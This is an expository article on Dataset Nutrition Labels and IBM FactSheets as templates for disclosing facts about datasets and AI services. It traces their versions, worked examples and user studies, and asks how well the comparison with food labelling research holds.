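# Dataset Nutrition Labels and IBM FactSheets as templates for AI disclosure

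## The Dataset Nutrition Label: a short standard summary for every dataset

Dataset Nutrition Labels and FactSheets are templates for AI disclosure, with fixed questions or fields that someone fills in to inform others about an AI system or the data used to train it. In 2018, fellows in a joint Harvard and MIT program proposed the Dataset Nutrition Label (the Label), a standardized summary of a dataset for people to read before they train a model on it. The same year, IBM researchers proposed the FactSheet, a document of facts about an AI service or model.

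A dataset is a collection of records, often a table with one row per case and one column per variable. A model is a program fitted to such records to give answers about new cases. An AI service is a function, such as translation, that customers use over the cloud, and it often combines several models and datasets. In supervised learning, a developer trains the model on past cases with known answers so that it reproduces their pattern. If prejudice shaped those answers, the model reproduces the prejudice too. Gaps in the data also cause harm. Face recognition systems have worked less well on some skin shades because the training images did not represent those shades properly.

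In 2018 most datasets came with little explanation. *The Dataset Nutrition Label* (Holland, Hosny and colleagues, 2018) reports an anonymous online survey of people who work with data. Of the respondents, 47% did some analysis of their data before building a model, and 74% had no explicit best practices for it at work. The researchers caution that the survey had a small reach and leaned toward Americans and Europeans in the private sector, so the percentages are rough. They also conclude that there is "widespread interest" in better practice, though neither figure measures interest.

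Other researchers were working on the same problem. In 2018, Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets, which are written answers about how a dataset was made and how people should use it. Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, which are short documents on a model's intended uses and measured performance.

### Checking the ingredients first

The Label came out of Assembly, a fellowship program that Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and the MIT Media Lab hosted. Kasia Chmielinski, who leads the project, recalls in Consumer Reports' *The Data Nutrition Project* that the team was snacking while discussing how to judge data found on the internet, and started talking about food labels. Team members noticed that they sometimes hesitated over unlabeled food, and wondered whether data workers could learn to hesitate over unlabeled data. The team produced a prototype and a paper in four months,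 and the group became the Data Nutrition Project, a nonprofit.

The label's premise, as set out in the Berkman Klein Center's *The “Dataset Nutrition Label Project” Tackles Dataset Health and Standards* (2019), is the saying "garbage in, garbage out". According to Holland and colleagues, developers tend to look for bias only after they have built, trained and deployed a model. When they find some, they return to the development stage and lose the time already spent, and the model may have hurt people in the meantime. Examining the data at the outset would avoid some of this harm, and a standard summary would make the examination quick enough that people actually do it.

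The Dataset Nutrition Label was meant to let data specialists compare several datasets side by side before choosing one, as a shopper compares two boxes of cereal. Its creators also hoped that people would come to question any dataset without a Label. They drew on studies of food and privacy labels, whose results they judged mostly favorable.

This assumes that a summary of the data can reveal a fault before anyone knows what the model will be used for. The first version of the Label relied heavily on that assumption, but the second mostly does not.

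### The seven modules of 2018

The 2018 prototype consists of separate modules, and the maker of a Label can combine whichever ones the dataset allows. The last two columns of this table give the authors' own ratings.

| Module | What goes in | What the reader sees | Manual effort | Exposure of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | File name, format, web address, keywords, size, license, dates, description | The same, with the share of missing cells | High | Low |
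| Provenance | Contacts for source and author, version history | The same | High | Low |
| Variables | A written description of each column | The same | High | Medium |
| Statistics | The columns themselves | Averages, most and least frequent entries, missing values | Low | Medium |
| Pair Plots | Any two columns | Histograms and heatmaps | Low | High |
| Probabilistic Model | The columns, with assumptions about their distributions | Plots of synthetic data | Medium | High |
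| Ground Truth Correlations | A column, plus outside data such as a census | Heatmaps of linear correlations | Medium | High |

Software can produce the Statistics and Pair Plots modules directly from the data file, but a person has to write the Metadata, Provenance, and Variables modules. The Probabilistic Model and Ground Truth Correlations modules need both software and human judgment, since someone must decide which question to analyze or which outside source to trust as a benchmark.

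The format requires only Metadata. A valid Label could therefore consist of a file name, a license, some dates and a percentage of missing cells, with no information about whom the data describe or leave out. This flexibility was deliberate, to let people start using the tool at once. But it weakens the comparison with food labels, because food manufacturers can't choose to omit the fat content.

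Holland and colleagues also suggest that an auditor could examine a Label in place of a dataset that its owner will not release. They call this prospect distant, perhaps because the three modules best suited to finding hidden patterns are also the three they rate high for exposure. They note that an adversary could in theory use published distributions to approximate the dataset's contents.

In their design, a web application called a label maker fills in as many fields as it can and alerts the user to the rest. It saves the result as a small structured text file, which a second application, the viewer, displays in black type on white according to the federal guidelines for the Nutrition Facts label. The prototype handled only tables, and the team kept to datasets of fewer than 10,000 rows. The paper opens with two examples of harm, gender bias in machine translation and skin-shade bias in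 face recognition, but the prototype could not label the text and images those systems learn from.

### Dollars for Docs

The team tested the format by labeling "Dollars for Docs", a database of payments from drug and medical device companies to doctors and teaching hospitals between August 2013 and December 2015. The nonprofit newsroom ProPublica compiled it from federal records. The Label in the paper describes a subset of 500 rows and 18 columns.

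The Statistics module adds useful detail here. Metadata lists 5.2% of cells as missing, but Statistics shows that the dollar amount, probably the column most users want, is missing from 9.4% of rows. The median payment is $14 and the mean is about $134, so a small number of large payments must be pulling the average up. Two hundred of the 500 rows concern a single drug, the blood thinner Xarelto, while the heartburn drug Aciphex appears once. Someone who read only Metadata, the required module, would be misled about the period the sample covers, because it gives the full range from 2013 to 2015, while 495 rows belong to the 2014 program year and the other five have no year.

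ProPublica gave each drug or device its own line, so a payment connected to several products appears on several lines, and a user who adds up the dollar column may count it more than once. The Label includes this information in the last sentence of the description field but doesn't mark it as a hazard.

With Pair Plots, a user can plot payment amounts against recipients' states and see that California and New York stand out. A sensible next step is to adjust for population. The Probabilistic Model module uses BayesDB, an open-source system from MIT, to infer a statistical model of the table and generate synthetic records from it. This lets a user ask about cases with little data, such as how likely a rarely listed drug is to attract payments in a particular state. *The Dataset Nutrition Label* treats the output as a flag for further investigation because it doesn't explain the pattern.

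Ground Truth Correlations is the most ambitious module, because it searches for something that no column records: whether payments follow the racial makeup of the places where the recipients work. The team took figures on race by zip code from the 2010 US census and calculated the Pearson correlation between these and the payments:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \; \sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

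Each $i$ is a zip code, $x_i$ is the share of its residents who belong to some census group, $y_i$ is the payment figure there, and the bars mark averages. The result is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising line, −1 if they lie on a falling one, and near 0 if there is no linear relation. A developer who sees a strong correlation learns that a model trained on payments could use location as a stand-in for race, even though the table has no race column.

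The prototype let users switch between total payments and spending per person, but the paper describes the results inconsistently. A figure caption describes negative correlations for the totals and positive ones for spending per person. The text reports a slight positive correlation between payments and white zip codes, a slight negative one for rural zip codes, and "similar overall trends" per person. A correlation can still change sign between totals and spending per person, as the invented numbers below show.

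| Zip code (invented) | Share of residents in group G | Population | Total payments | Payments per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 40,000 | $80,000 | $2 |
| B | 40% | 20,000 | $60,000 | $3 |
| C | 60% | 10,000 | $50,000 | $5 |
| D | 80% | 5,000 | $30,000 | $6 |

The group's share has a correlation of about −0.99 with total payments and about +0.99 with payments per person. Total payments fall from A to D because the populations shrink, while payments per person rise. Which correlation should worry a developer depends on what the model will predict, and the module doesn't include that information.

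It has other weaknesses. Pearson's formula detects only straight-line relationships. The 18 columns on the printed Label include the recipient's state but no zip code, so a reader could not repeat the comparison from the labeled table alone. Holland and colleagues write that a faulty benchmark would make the comparison useless or even harmful, and propose Labels for the benchmark datasets as well. They also concede that a Label might not prompt the right questions, since zip code is a well-known proxy for race but there are many others.

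### The second generation: alerts for a chosen use

In *The Dataset Nutrition Label (2nd Gen)*, written for a 2020 workshop and posted in 2022, Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues describe a thorough redesign. After the first release, they had asked dataset owners, data scientists, analysts and product managers for their views. People told them that one fixed Label could not serve everybody, because a single dataset can be used in many different systems. Many data scientists wanted to deal with problems in their data but lacked the time, the expertise or a suitable tool. People who evaluate a dataset usually have a purpose in mind already, so they look for problems relevant to it instead of browsing. The paper does not give the number of people consulted, and the team did not test the new design against the old one.

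The new Label is an interactive web page with three panes. The Overview pane summarizes the dataset, partly through nine badges. The Data Nutrition Project's *The Dataset Nutrition Label* lists them. They show whether the data had a quality review and an ethical review, whether the data are about people, whether they include individual-level data, and whether they include information on subpopulations. The others give the license, the type of funder, how often the data change, and whether they come from one source or several.

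In the Use Cases & Alerts pane, the user picks an intended use and then a "Prediction", which is what the model should estimate. For a set of skin lesion images from 2018, one option is to identify the diagnosis in an image. The pane then shows only the alerts relevant to that choice. Red alerts mark issues with no known remedy, such as missing data. Yellow alerts mark issues that have a remedy, such as a license whose terms the user can follow. Green alerts give information that requires no action. Some alerts also name the communities that the problem could harm.

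One Label covers New York City housing data. Chmielinski explains for Consumer Reports that the data could be used to predict the number of rent-stabilized apartments in the city, but that some of the recorded counts are estimates. The Label includes an alert about this, with instructions for finding and removing the estimates. Chmielinski compares such alerts to allergen warnings, which state that a food contains gluten so shoppers don't have to look for it in the ingredients. A similar alert could warn users about the risk of double-counting in Dollars for Docs.

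The third pane, Dataset Info, is closest to ordinary documentation. It covers description, composition, provenance, collection and management. Chmielinski and colleagues took many of its questions directly from *Datasheets for Datasets*, with changes based on other frameworks and on comments from colleagues. Some answers generate green notices automatically. The second Label is therefore partly a datasheet. It keeps the long answers, but the chosen use determines which warnings are most prominent.

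The 2020 redesign dropped the statistics to concentrate on qualitative information, with plans to bring quantitative modules back later. A computed correlation can reveal something that even the dataset's creator didn't know, whereas an alert records a problem that somebody has already noticed. The redesign therefore made the Label much better at passing on existing knowledge, but removed most of its capacity to reveal anything new. That is probably a good trade-off for a developer using an unfamiliar dataset, provided that someone well informed wrote the alerts.

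The team built its new prototypes with people who fit that description. The prototypes covered state-level figures from the COVID Tracking Project, the New York housing data, and two collections of melanoma images. The team partnered with Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital, on the image collections, which were the Label's first use on data other than tables.

### The third generation and its upkeep

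The Data Nutrition Project's website dates the third generation of the Label to 2022. This version is designed around a data scientist searching for a dataset for a particular purpose. It covers the intended use and other known uses, how the data were cleaned, managed and curated, any ethical or technical reviews, which subpopulations the data include, and potential risks or limitations. Consumer Reports' *Data Nutrition Project* describes the layout: a bar about the Label across the top, metadata down the left side, and on the right a matrix of use cases above a panel of "inference risks". High-risk uses now appear alongside intended ones. The same page gives early 2023 as the planned launch, so the 2022 date may refer to the design rather than a public release.

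The accompanying Label Maker tool takes the user through 51 questions and produces a Label from the answers, according to Data x Direction's *Data Tools*, a newsletter guide for data teams. The guide warns that so much manual judgment can make Labels inconsistent, and that the method works best on structured data and may work poorly on text, images or sensor readings. The melanoma Labels, made with a hospital's help, show that it can at least be used on images.

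It is uncertain whether anyone still maintains the Label in 2026. The newest publication on the Data Nutrition Project website dates from 2024. The Civic Tech Field Guide's directory entry, *The Data Nutrition Project*, last modified in April 2025, lists the project as active. The most recent sign of work is *Improving dataset transparency in dermatologic Artificial Intelligence using a dataset nutrition label* (Li, Taylor and colleagues, 2025), a November paper co-authored by Chmielinski that took the idea further into dermatology. It suggests the research project was still active at the end of 2025, but it is little evidence of whether the Label Maker still gets regular updates, and there has been no sign of a fourth generation.

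### Who writes the Label

Like any description of a dataset, a Label can become outdated when the data change. Chmielinski and colleagues put a date on every Label and argue that most of its content stays valid as long as the dataset's structure and uses stay the same. That seems fair when new rows are added to a familiar table, but it is less convincing when the conditions the data describe change. The researchers acknowledge that for data such as COVID-19 figures, some harms may come to light only in later versions.

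A Label lists the common use cases that the Data Nutrition Project, the dataset's owners and subject experts thought of. The project advises anyone planning a different use to consult an expert. Readers with unusual plans therefore get the least from the alerts, though they arguably need warnings most. A short list of alerts could even wrongly reassure them.

It is less clear who can write a Label when the data are proprietary, because an outside group needs access to the data. The Data Nutrition Project wrote its prototype Labels with the datasets' owners and used open datasets to avoid this problem. It considered automating the process for closed datasets. It now also offers a service in which it works with organizations to build certified Labels for private datasets.

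The 2018 paper deliberately left open who should make a Label. Whoever creates a dataset is responsible for its datasheet, but anyone could make a Label, and Holland and colleagues suggested only that it might state who made it and how they were related to the data. Owners know the most about a dataset but have the most to lose from a red alert, while outsiders have less to hide but may not know where the problems are. Chmielinski and colleagues warned that someone might use a Label to "ethics-wash" a dataset with known faults. They considered this impossible with the 2020 version but possible with later ones, presumably because the project itself helped make every Label at the time. With the Label Maker, an owner can answer the 51 questions alone, and the Data Nutrition Project says it is still refining its process for validating the results.

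## IBM FactSheets: a supplier's declaration for a whole AI service

The company that supplies an AI service fills in its IBM FactSheet, whereas the Dataset Nutrition Label left open who should write one. *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018) took the idea from the supplier's declaration of conformity, a document in which manufacturers in telecommunications, transportation and other industries vouch for their own products.

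### Declaration and certification

A supplier's declaration is a written assurance that a product meets a standard or technical regulation. The supplier relies on its own quality control or on tests that it runs or commissions, according to *The Use of Supplier's Declaration of Conformity*, a note from the US standards institute NIST. It may use an accredited laboratory but doesn't have to, which saves time and money. A certification is an assurance from an organization independent of both maker and user. It may inspire more confidence because the certifier has to be free of commercial and financial pressure, as Carnahan and Phelps (2018) explain in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a longer NIST guide.

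Who checks a product and whether the law requires the check are separate questions, as examples from the two NIST documents show. Arnold and colleagues combine them when they contrast declarations, which are often voluntary, with mandatory certifications.

| Product | Who checks it | Does the law require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicles | The manufacturer | Yes |
| Children's products | An independent laboratory | Yes |
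| Energy Star appliances | An independent certifier | No |
| AI services with a FactSheet, as first proposed | The supplier | No |

FactSheets began with the least outside control of the four. Carnahan and Phelps write that declarations generally suit cases where a faulty product would do little harm, penalties exist, or someone can take the product off the market. The American National Standards Institute, in *U.S. Conformity Assessment System*, adds that the industry should have a history of compliance. AI services in 2018 fit these conditions poorly. Arnold and colleagues justify FactSheets by pointing to credit, court and medical decisions, where mistakes can do a lot of harm.

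A carmaker declares that a car meets federal safety standards, but no comparable standards existed for the fairness or robustness of an AI service. A FactSheet therefore sets no passing threshold. The supplier reports how the service performed, and the customer has to judge whether that is good enough.

### Why document the service?

Arnold and colleagues give three reasons for describing the finished service instead of its parts. Developers who build on a service send it inputs and receive outputs without handling the models or datasets behind it. They also tend to know less about machine learning than the data scientists who made the service, so they need the facts in a standard form. Finally, a system can be unsafe even when its components are safe, and it may be possible to build a safe system from unsafe components.

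One example in the FactSheets paper is a service that translates speech from one language into speech in another, using separate models for recognition, translation and speech synthesis. Suppose, hypothetically, that the recognizer gets 95% of sentences right and the translator gets 95% right when given a correct transcript. If the errors are independent, the two together get about 90% right (0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90). The result could be worse if the translator's developers tested it only on edited text, because transcripts of speech contain false starts and often lack punctuation. Separate documents for the two models would each list 95%, so only a test of the whole service would reveal the drop.

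### The five groups of questions

The questions fall into five groups: purpose, basic performance, safety, security and lineage, which is the history of the data and models that an auditor would need after an accident. To show what answers might look like, Arnold and colleagues wrote a FactSheet for an imaginary company, Raj Kumar Biometrics Services. Its service takes a fingerprint and an identity number and reports whether the print matches the one on file. A typical customer makes electronic locks for call centers.

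| Group | Sample question | The fingerprint company's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | In what settings did you test the service? | Only with call center employees, and without domain experts |
| Basic performance | Did any third party test it? | No, though one could do so through the interface that customers use |
| Safety | Do people whom the service harms have any redress? | No |
| Security | Do you have procedures to prevent unsuitable uses? | No, although nobody should use it to investigate crimes |
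| Lineage | How did you train the models? | "Proprietary" |

The performance section takes some expertise to read. Fingerprint systems typically give each comparison a similarity score and accept the print if the score reaches a threshold $t$. Two kinds of error follow:

$$\text{FMR}(t) = \frac{\text{impostor attempts scoring at least } t}{\text{all impostor attempts}} \qquad \text{FNMR}(t) = \frac{\text{genuine attempts scoring below } t}{\text{all genuine attempts}}$$

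A higher threshold keeps out more impostors (a lower false match rate, FMR) but also turns away more legitimate users (a higher false non-match rate, FNMR). The company reports an equal error rate of 3.7%, the value at the threshold where the two rates are equal. The service turns away 6.0% of legitimate users when the threshold lets in 1% of impostors, and 12.4% when it lets in none. If 1,000 call center employees each tried once, the door would stay shut for about 37, 60 or 124 of them at these three thresholds. The FactSheet doesn't give the threshold in use, so the lock maker can't tell which figure to expect.

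Comparing the sections reveals other problems. In the safety section, the company warns that the service works less well for people with a history of manual labor. But it then reports no systematic differences between groups, based on a test of its own employees and other office workers in the building. It has tested the service only on call center staff, yet lists bank access control among past uses. The training data include the public dataset that also supplied the test data, although the company says it measured performance on a held-out part.

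Arnold and colleagues note that a real supplier would answer in much more detail, so some of these gaps are probably shorthand. The example still makes a decent case for the format, because a buyer who read only the error rates would never learn about the manual laborers. The 2019 journal version keeps the questions but leaves out the examples.

### Additions, versions and trade secrets

A supplier can add test results to a FactSheet but can't remove any. This keeps unfavorable results on the record once they are published, but doesn't oblige the supplier to publish them. Every change to the service requires a new version of the FactSheet, so customers get a series of fixed records and can look up which version of the service was running when something went wrong. They can also compare the live service with the figures from development.

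Suppliers may ignore questions that don't apply, and both "N/A" and "Proprietary" are valid answers. Arnold and colleagues still expect some disclosure from suppliers that keep details secret. For example, a company that sells fraud detection for health insurance claims could withhold its algorithm, but it should still name the general class of algorithm and provide sample outputs with explanations. The question list doesn't enforce this. The fingerprint company answers "Proprietary" when asked for the date of the last model update, even though the first section of its FactSheet dates the current algorithm to April 2010.

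When a service contains another company's model, its FactSheet should also include facts from that company, ideally as a separate FactSheet. Arnold and colleagues expect market forces to lead to this, much as retailers pass customers' demands on to suppliers. They admit that a FactSheet can't stop a customer from misusing a service. But it could form the basis of a service level agreement, a contract about what the service must deliver, which might partly make up for the lack of penalties.

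### From voluntary use to certification

Arnold and colleagues wanted FactSheets to be voluntary at first, because suppliers and customers still had to agree on the questions and suppliers needed freedom to innovate. They expected that customers would reward disclosure and that peer pressure would then make FactSheets a de facto requirement, as with Energy Star. That comparison is a little awkward, since Energy Star relies on independent certification.

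The economic argument for FactSheets comes from George Akerlof's 1970 paper on the "market for lemons" (a lemon is a bad used car), where sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. Suppose half the services on a market are worth $100 to a buyer and half are worth $40 (these figures are also invented). A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average, $70. If a good service costs $80 to provide, its supplier withdraws. Buyers then expect only bad services, and the price falls to $40. If good suppliers could show their quality, they could charge more than $80 and stay in business.

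This works only if buyers can trust the FactSheet, and a bad supplier can write a flattering one as easily as a good supplier can. Arnold and colleagues recognize this risk and want the industry to standardize metrics and test conditions precisely enough that customers could repeat the tests themselves, which might make third-party testing unnecessary. But they also write that many businesses lack the expertise to evaluate AI services, and those businesses would presumably struggle to repeat the tests.

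Arnold and colleagues also cite an objection from Paul Nemitz, who argued in 2018 that industry's participation is welcome but should not stand in the way of legislation. They don't answer this directly. Elsewhere they warn that mandatory outside validation of immature requirements could stifle a young industry. That is a reason to delay certification, but a legislature could require suppliers to publish FactSheets without requiring certification.

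IBM's researchers expect third-party certification to be the last step, and only for the highest-stakes uses, for regulated business processes and enterprise applications, and for the public sector. They compare such services to children's toys, for which a supplier's own declaration is not enough. The credit, court and medical uses that motivate the paper would be among the first to need more than a FactSheet.

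### Developers try the questions

IBM soon tried the format on its own staff. For *Experiences with Improving the Transparency of AI Models and Services* (2019), Hind, Houde and colleagues first interviewed six data scientists, half of them from outside their organization. They then gave nine IBM developers a sample FactSheet with 39 questions and answers, and asked each to write one about a model of their own for an imagined customer choosing among models in an online marketplace. Later, six of the nine answered a shorter list of ten questions in one-hour sessions with a researcher.

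All nine developers and all but one of the interviewees saw value in FactSheets. Hind and colleagues found that much of the appeal came from the belief that software could collect most of the facts. Software can compute a model's accuracy, but a person has to explain what the model is for and where it should not be used.

Developers forgot a surprising amount, including how they had transformed their training data and which settings they had tried. Reconstructing the transformations for one FactSheet took several hours over two days, even though the table had only 1,000 rows and 25 columns and the data scientist who had done the work was still available.

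Participants were also uneasy about recording facts that might reflect badly on their data, their testing or the fairness of their model. Most developers assumed bias wasn't an issue for them and marked the question "N/A", even when the researchers' follow-up questions showed that it might be. So "N/A" can hide a problem even when the supplier is honest. Hind and colleagues suggest replacing the blank answer field with a guided series of questions.

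Several participants didn't know how much they could reveal without helping competitors, and many couldn't guess what a reader would need. Deciding what to include was easier when the readers were known. In financial services, separate teams write documents of around 100 pages for particular regulators with known criteria.

The developers appreciated the ten-question list but still found it difficult and time-consuming to complete. It also disclosed much less. Bias was reduced to one item under performance metrics, and the questions about consent, third-party testing and security breaches were removed. Because everyone was writing for an imaginary marketplace, suppliers with real competitors reading would probably be more guarded than the trial suggests.

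### Seven steps to a template

The next paper tackled the problem of the unknown reader. In *A Methodology for Creating AI FactSheets* (2020), Richards, Piorkowski and colleagues propose that each organization set up a FactSheets team, which designs a template for the organization's own readers in seven steps:

1. Ask future readers what decisions they make and what they need to know.
2. Ask the people who build and run models what facts they can supply.
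3. Draft a template.
4. Fill it in as a trial run.
5. Have the people who actually hold the facts fill it in for a real model.
6. Have readers judge the content and the presentation while imagining that they are using the FactSheet for their work.
7. Repeat the process for other readers and purposes.

Richards and colleagues, who had documented nearly two dozen models by then, say that half an hour with one person in each role is enough to begin. The ten questions from the earlier trial became the template for IBM's open catalog of models, which included one that detects 80 kinds of object in photographs.

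In the paper's hypothetical example, a city uses this model to sort residents' photos of damaged property and send repair crews. A developer browsing the catalog wants to know the model's inputs, outputs and accuracy. A city ethics board would ask how the service handles personal data and whether it is fair. If the model does worse on photos of crowded streets, for example, less crowded and more affluent neighborhoods might get more repairs. The board would therefore need a different template from the developer's for the same model.

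In 2018, the main goal was to identify a common set of properties. Richards and colleagues instead accept that organizations using their method won't converge on a single template, which makes it harder for buyers to compare services from two companies.

### The healthcare evaluation

*Evaluating a Methodology for Increasing AI Transparency* (Piorkowski, Richards and Hind, 2022) reports on a healthcare AI organization that used the method for three months on four models. One helped investigators of Medicaid fraud find relevant insurance policy text, and another predicted the risk of death during a hospital stay. The other two concerned surgical complications and populations whose health might improve with better social conditions. The researchers held 17 interviews with 16 people, six who had written FactSheets and ten who read them. Only the Medicaid and mortality FactSheets were complete,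 so each reader judged one of those two.

Writers reported spending 6 to 24 hours documenting a model, including meetings. Two people reported a total of 39 hours on the Medicaid FactSheet, and three people reported a total of 33 hours on the mortality FactSheet. Piorkowski and colleagues write that the organization could reuse the first template "with very little additional work". The reported hours are only weak evidence for this, because one data scientist spent 24 hours on the surgical FactSheet, which started from that template and was still unfinished.

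One writer on the Medicaid team skipped the conversations with readers to save time, and the team then had to rewrite much of the draft. In five of the seven interviews with writers, people said the method had uncovered new documentation needs, such as the conditions under which a customer should stop using the model. The paper prints most of the template, but none of the printed fields covers consent or redress, which were both on the 2018 list. One printed field does cover what sets the model apart in the market.

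Nine of the ten readers preferred the FactSheet to earlier documents, mainly because it gathered scattered information in one place. The tenth already knew the mortality model's documentation and saw no benefit. Readers in different jobs still found different information lacking.

| Reader | Examples of what was missing |
|---|---|
| Product manager | Existing deployments, customers, prices |
| Regulatory specialist | Known risks, steps taken to reduce them |
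| Customer-facing staff | What the metrics mean for the business, results for a particular customer |
| Business analyst | Which metric values are good or bad |
| Researcher | Data sources, data cleaning, definitions of bias |
| Data scientist | Customer feedback, history of evaluations |
| Domain expert, consultant, database administrator | Nothing |

The missing price is a minor inconvenience, but the regulatory specialist also had to ask for known risks, which is more worrying because informing customers about risks was a main purpose of the original FactSheet. The business analyst's request follows from the missing pass mark. Without a standard, someone who isn't a data scientist may not know whether a score is acceptable.

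The evidence for the method is thin. Piorkowski, Richards and Hind, who had all helped devise it, studied one organization with two finished FactSheets. Readers compared these with older documents from memory. The listed roles did not include patients or Medicaid recipients. The interviews measured satisfaction but not whether anyone made a better decision. To test that, researchers could give some readers a FactSheet and others the old documents, then ask both groups to pick a model for a job that one candidate is known to do badly.

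## Does the comparison with food labels hold for AI?

Researchers have studied food labels for decades, and that record lends both AI templates some credibility. The Nutrition Facts label, required on packaged food in the US under a 1990 law, compares the nutrients in a serving with a Daily Value, a reference amount for one day's diet. Holland and colleagues argue that this lets shoppers judge a food at the moment they choose it. They cite a survey by the International Food Information Council in which more than 80% of consumers reported looking at the label when deciding what to buy or eat, and 4% said they never used it. Five years after the law passed, about a third of consumers told the Food Marketing Institute they had stopped buying a food because of something they read on the label. Both surveys rely on people's own accounts, and people may overstate how carefully they shop.

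A second precedent is the "privacy nutrition label," which researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Microsoft designed to summarize how a company collects, uses and shares personal data. In user tests, people found information faster and more accurately with the label than with other formats, and enjoyed reading it more. So a label can help readers with subjects other than food, even when no law requires it, although these tests did not measure whether it affected people's later choices.

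Arnold and colleagues mention food labels and Energy Star more narrowly, as standard formats that help when a product's makers know more about it than its users do.

### Units and reference values

A milligram of sodium is the same in soup and cereal. *What is the Likely Impact of the Proposed Food and Drug Administration Front-of-Package Criteria on the Labeling of Foods?* (2026), a commentary on a planned US label, gives the recommended daily limit as 2,300 milligrams. A soup with 690 milligrams contains 30% of that limit, which a shopper can understand without knowing any chemistry.

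Datasets have no such yardstick. The Label for Dollars for Docs listed 5.2% of cells as missing, but a reader can't tell whether that is a lot. Models have a similar problem. Arnold and colleagues point out that developers lack a standard way to score errors, even within one application area, and use different methods to estimate how a model will do on new cases. Some hold back one set of records for testing, while others rotate through the data so that each part serves once as the test set, so two suppliers who both report 95% accuracy may have measured different things.

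The 2018 Label's closest equivalent to a Daily Value was its comparison with the census, but the comparison included no threshold at which a link between payments and race became unacceptable.

A more promising reply is that the Daily Value is itself a convention, and one that confused many shoppers, according to Holland and colleagues. Specialists could agree on conventions for their own fields. *The CLeAR Documentation Framework for AI Transparency* (Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of software that looks for cancer in scans. Its main measure would probably be sensitivity, the share of real cancers it detects, whereas accuracy might be enough for a spam filter. Each convention would cover only one kind of system, so readers would still lack a scale that works across all AI systems, as the Daily Value does across foods.

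### One label, many uses

Piorkowski and colleagues accept that a universal "AI nutritional label" may suit general transparency goals, but they argue that it "will leave gaps" because readers' needs depend on the use case, model, field and applicable regulations. Feedback from readers in their healthcare study supported this. Similar feedback had already led the Data Nutrition Project to rebuild the Label around alerts for a chosen use.

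Food is more like AI in this respect than it first appears. The 2026 commentary cites a joint statement by two UN agencies, the WHO and the FAO, that limits on fat, sugar and salt apply to a person's total diet and not necessarily to single foods. Peanuts are harmless to most people but dangerous to a few. Food labels address these differences by giving everyone the same facts and letting each buyer apply them. This is harder with AI because the relevant facts also vary from one dataset to another. Documentation for a speech dataset may need to include the dialect in each clip, which does not apply to a collection of photographs.

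Tailoring can make disclosures harder to compare, as the CLeAR paper illustrates with the two templates. Dataset Nutrition Labels use the same questions for every dataset, so some of the answers are irrelevant to some data. FactSheets let the owner write custom questions, so two FactSheets may not be comparable.

Piorkowski and colleagues expect "base plus extensions" to become the usual compromise. Every document would share a core on the model's purpose, training data, inputs and outputs, and each field would add its own questions. But competing models may differ little in the core. Two models that predict deaths in hospital would probably have similar entries for purpose and inputs, so a buyer would have to choose between them on the extensions.

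In 2020, Chmielinski and colleagues planned an interface for the Label for comparing datasets for a specific use. This is narrower than comparing every food on the shelf, but it fits the decision a developer has to make.

### Shoppers and specialists

Holland and colleagues named data specialists as the Label's primary audience, and FactSheets are meant for developers who build on a service. The survey figures on shoppers are therefore weak evidence of how either document would perform.

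Labels should in principle reach specialists more easily than shoppers. Specialists choose datasets and services for a living, they have some training, and one informed choice can protect everyone the resulting system affects. A public version is also conceivable. Holland and colleagues note that many of their modules require no expertise to interpret, and the CLeAR paper recommends separate versions for separate audiences. A data scientist may want performance figures, a compliance officer may want the license, and a person judged by the system may want to know its biases.

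The difference in incentives is harder to answer. Shoppers who ignore a food label eat the food themselves, but a developer who ignores a warning about patients missing from a dataset usually isn't one of those patients. The developer is more like a restaurant cook who reads ingredient lists on behalf of the diners. Health inspectors and angry customers keep cooks careful, and documentation for specialists probably needs similar checks on the people who use it.

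### Do labels change what people do?

The best evidence that separates food labels' effects on buyers from their effects on producers is a meta-analysis by Shangguan, Afshin and colleagues (2019). *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors* pooled the results of 60 intervention studies from 11 countries, which tested labels on packages, menus and supermarket shelves.

| Outcome | Average change | 95% confidence interval | Number of studies |
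|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers: calories | −6.6% | −8.8% to −4.4% | 31 |
| Consumers: total fat | −10.6% | −17.7% to −3.5% | 13 |
| Consumers: other unhealthy options | −13.0% | −25.7% to −0.2% | 16 |
| Consumers: vegetables | +13.5% | 2.4% to 24.6% | 5 |
| Producers: sodium in products | −8.9% | −17.3% to −0.6% | 4 |
| Producers: artificial trans fat in products | −64.3% | −91.1% to −37.5% | 3 |

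Labels had no significant effect on how much saturated fat, fruit or whole grain people ate. Many of the studies were not randomized, restaurant studies often covered a single meal, and too few looked at obesity or other health outcomes to support a conclusion, according to Tufts Now's *Front and center* (2018). *Calorie (energy) labelling for changing selection and consumption of food or alcohol* (Clarke, Pechey and colleagues, 2025), a later review of 25 studies of calorie labels, points to a smaller effect on buyers. People selected 1.8% fewer calories on average, or about 11 calories on a 600-calorie meal, according to Cochrane's *Calorie labelling leads to modest reductions in selection and consumption*.

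The largest effect in the table comes from manufacturers changing their recipes, though it rests on three studies. This suggests that AI documentation could work even if few people read it, since a dataset's owner might fix a fault to avoid disclosing it. Holland and colleagues predicted something similar, that data collection would improve if people expected datasets to be explained. One team member in IBM's healthcare study said the FactSheet was "forcing us to answer questions about our model" that the team had never documented.

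But sodium and trans fat are additives, and Dariush Mozaffarian, the meta-analysis's senior author, suggests in the Tufts Now article that companies may find additives easier to change than natural ingredients. Similarly, an unclear license or an undocumented column in a dataset is easier to fix than missing data on most of the population, which someone would have to collect.

Label design may also matter, though the evidence conflicts. Shangguan and colleagues found no consistent difference between types of label, or between voluntary and mandatory ones. Other reviews favor interpretive labels, which show a rating, such as a red light, as well as an amount. In *Front-of-Package Nutrition Labeling and Its Impact on Food Industry Practices* (2023), neither study of non-interpretive labels found reformulation, while all but one of the articles on interpretive labels found some.

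*Impact of color-coded and warning nutrition labelling schemes* (2021) puts the odds ratio for choosing a healthier product at 1.5 with traffic-light labels and 3.61 with nutrient warnings. If 20% of shoppers would choose the healthier product without a label, about 27% would choose it with traffic-light labels and about 47% with warnings.

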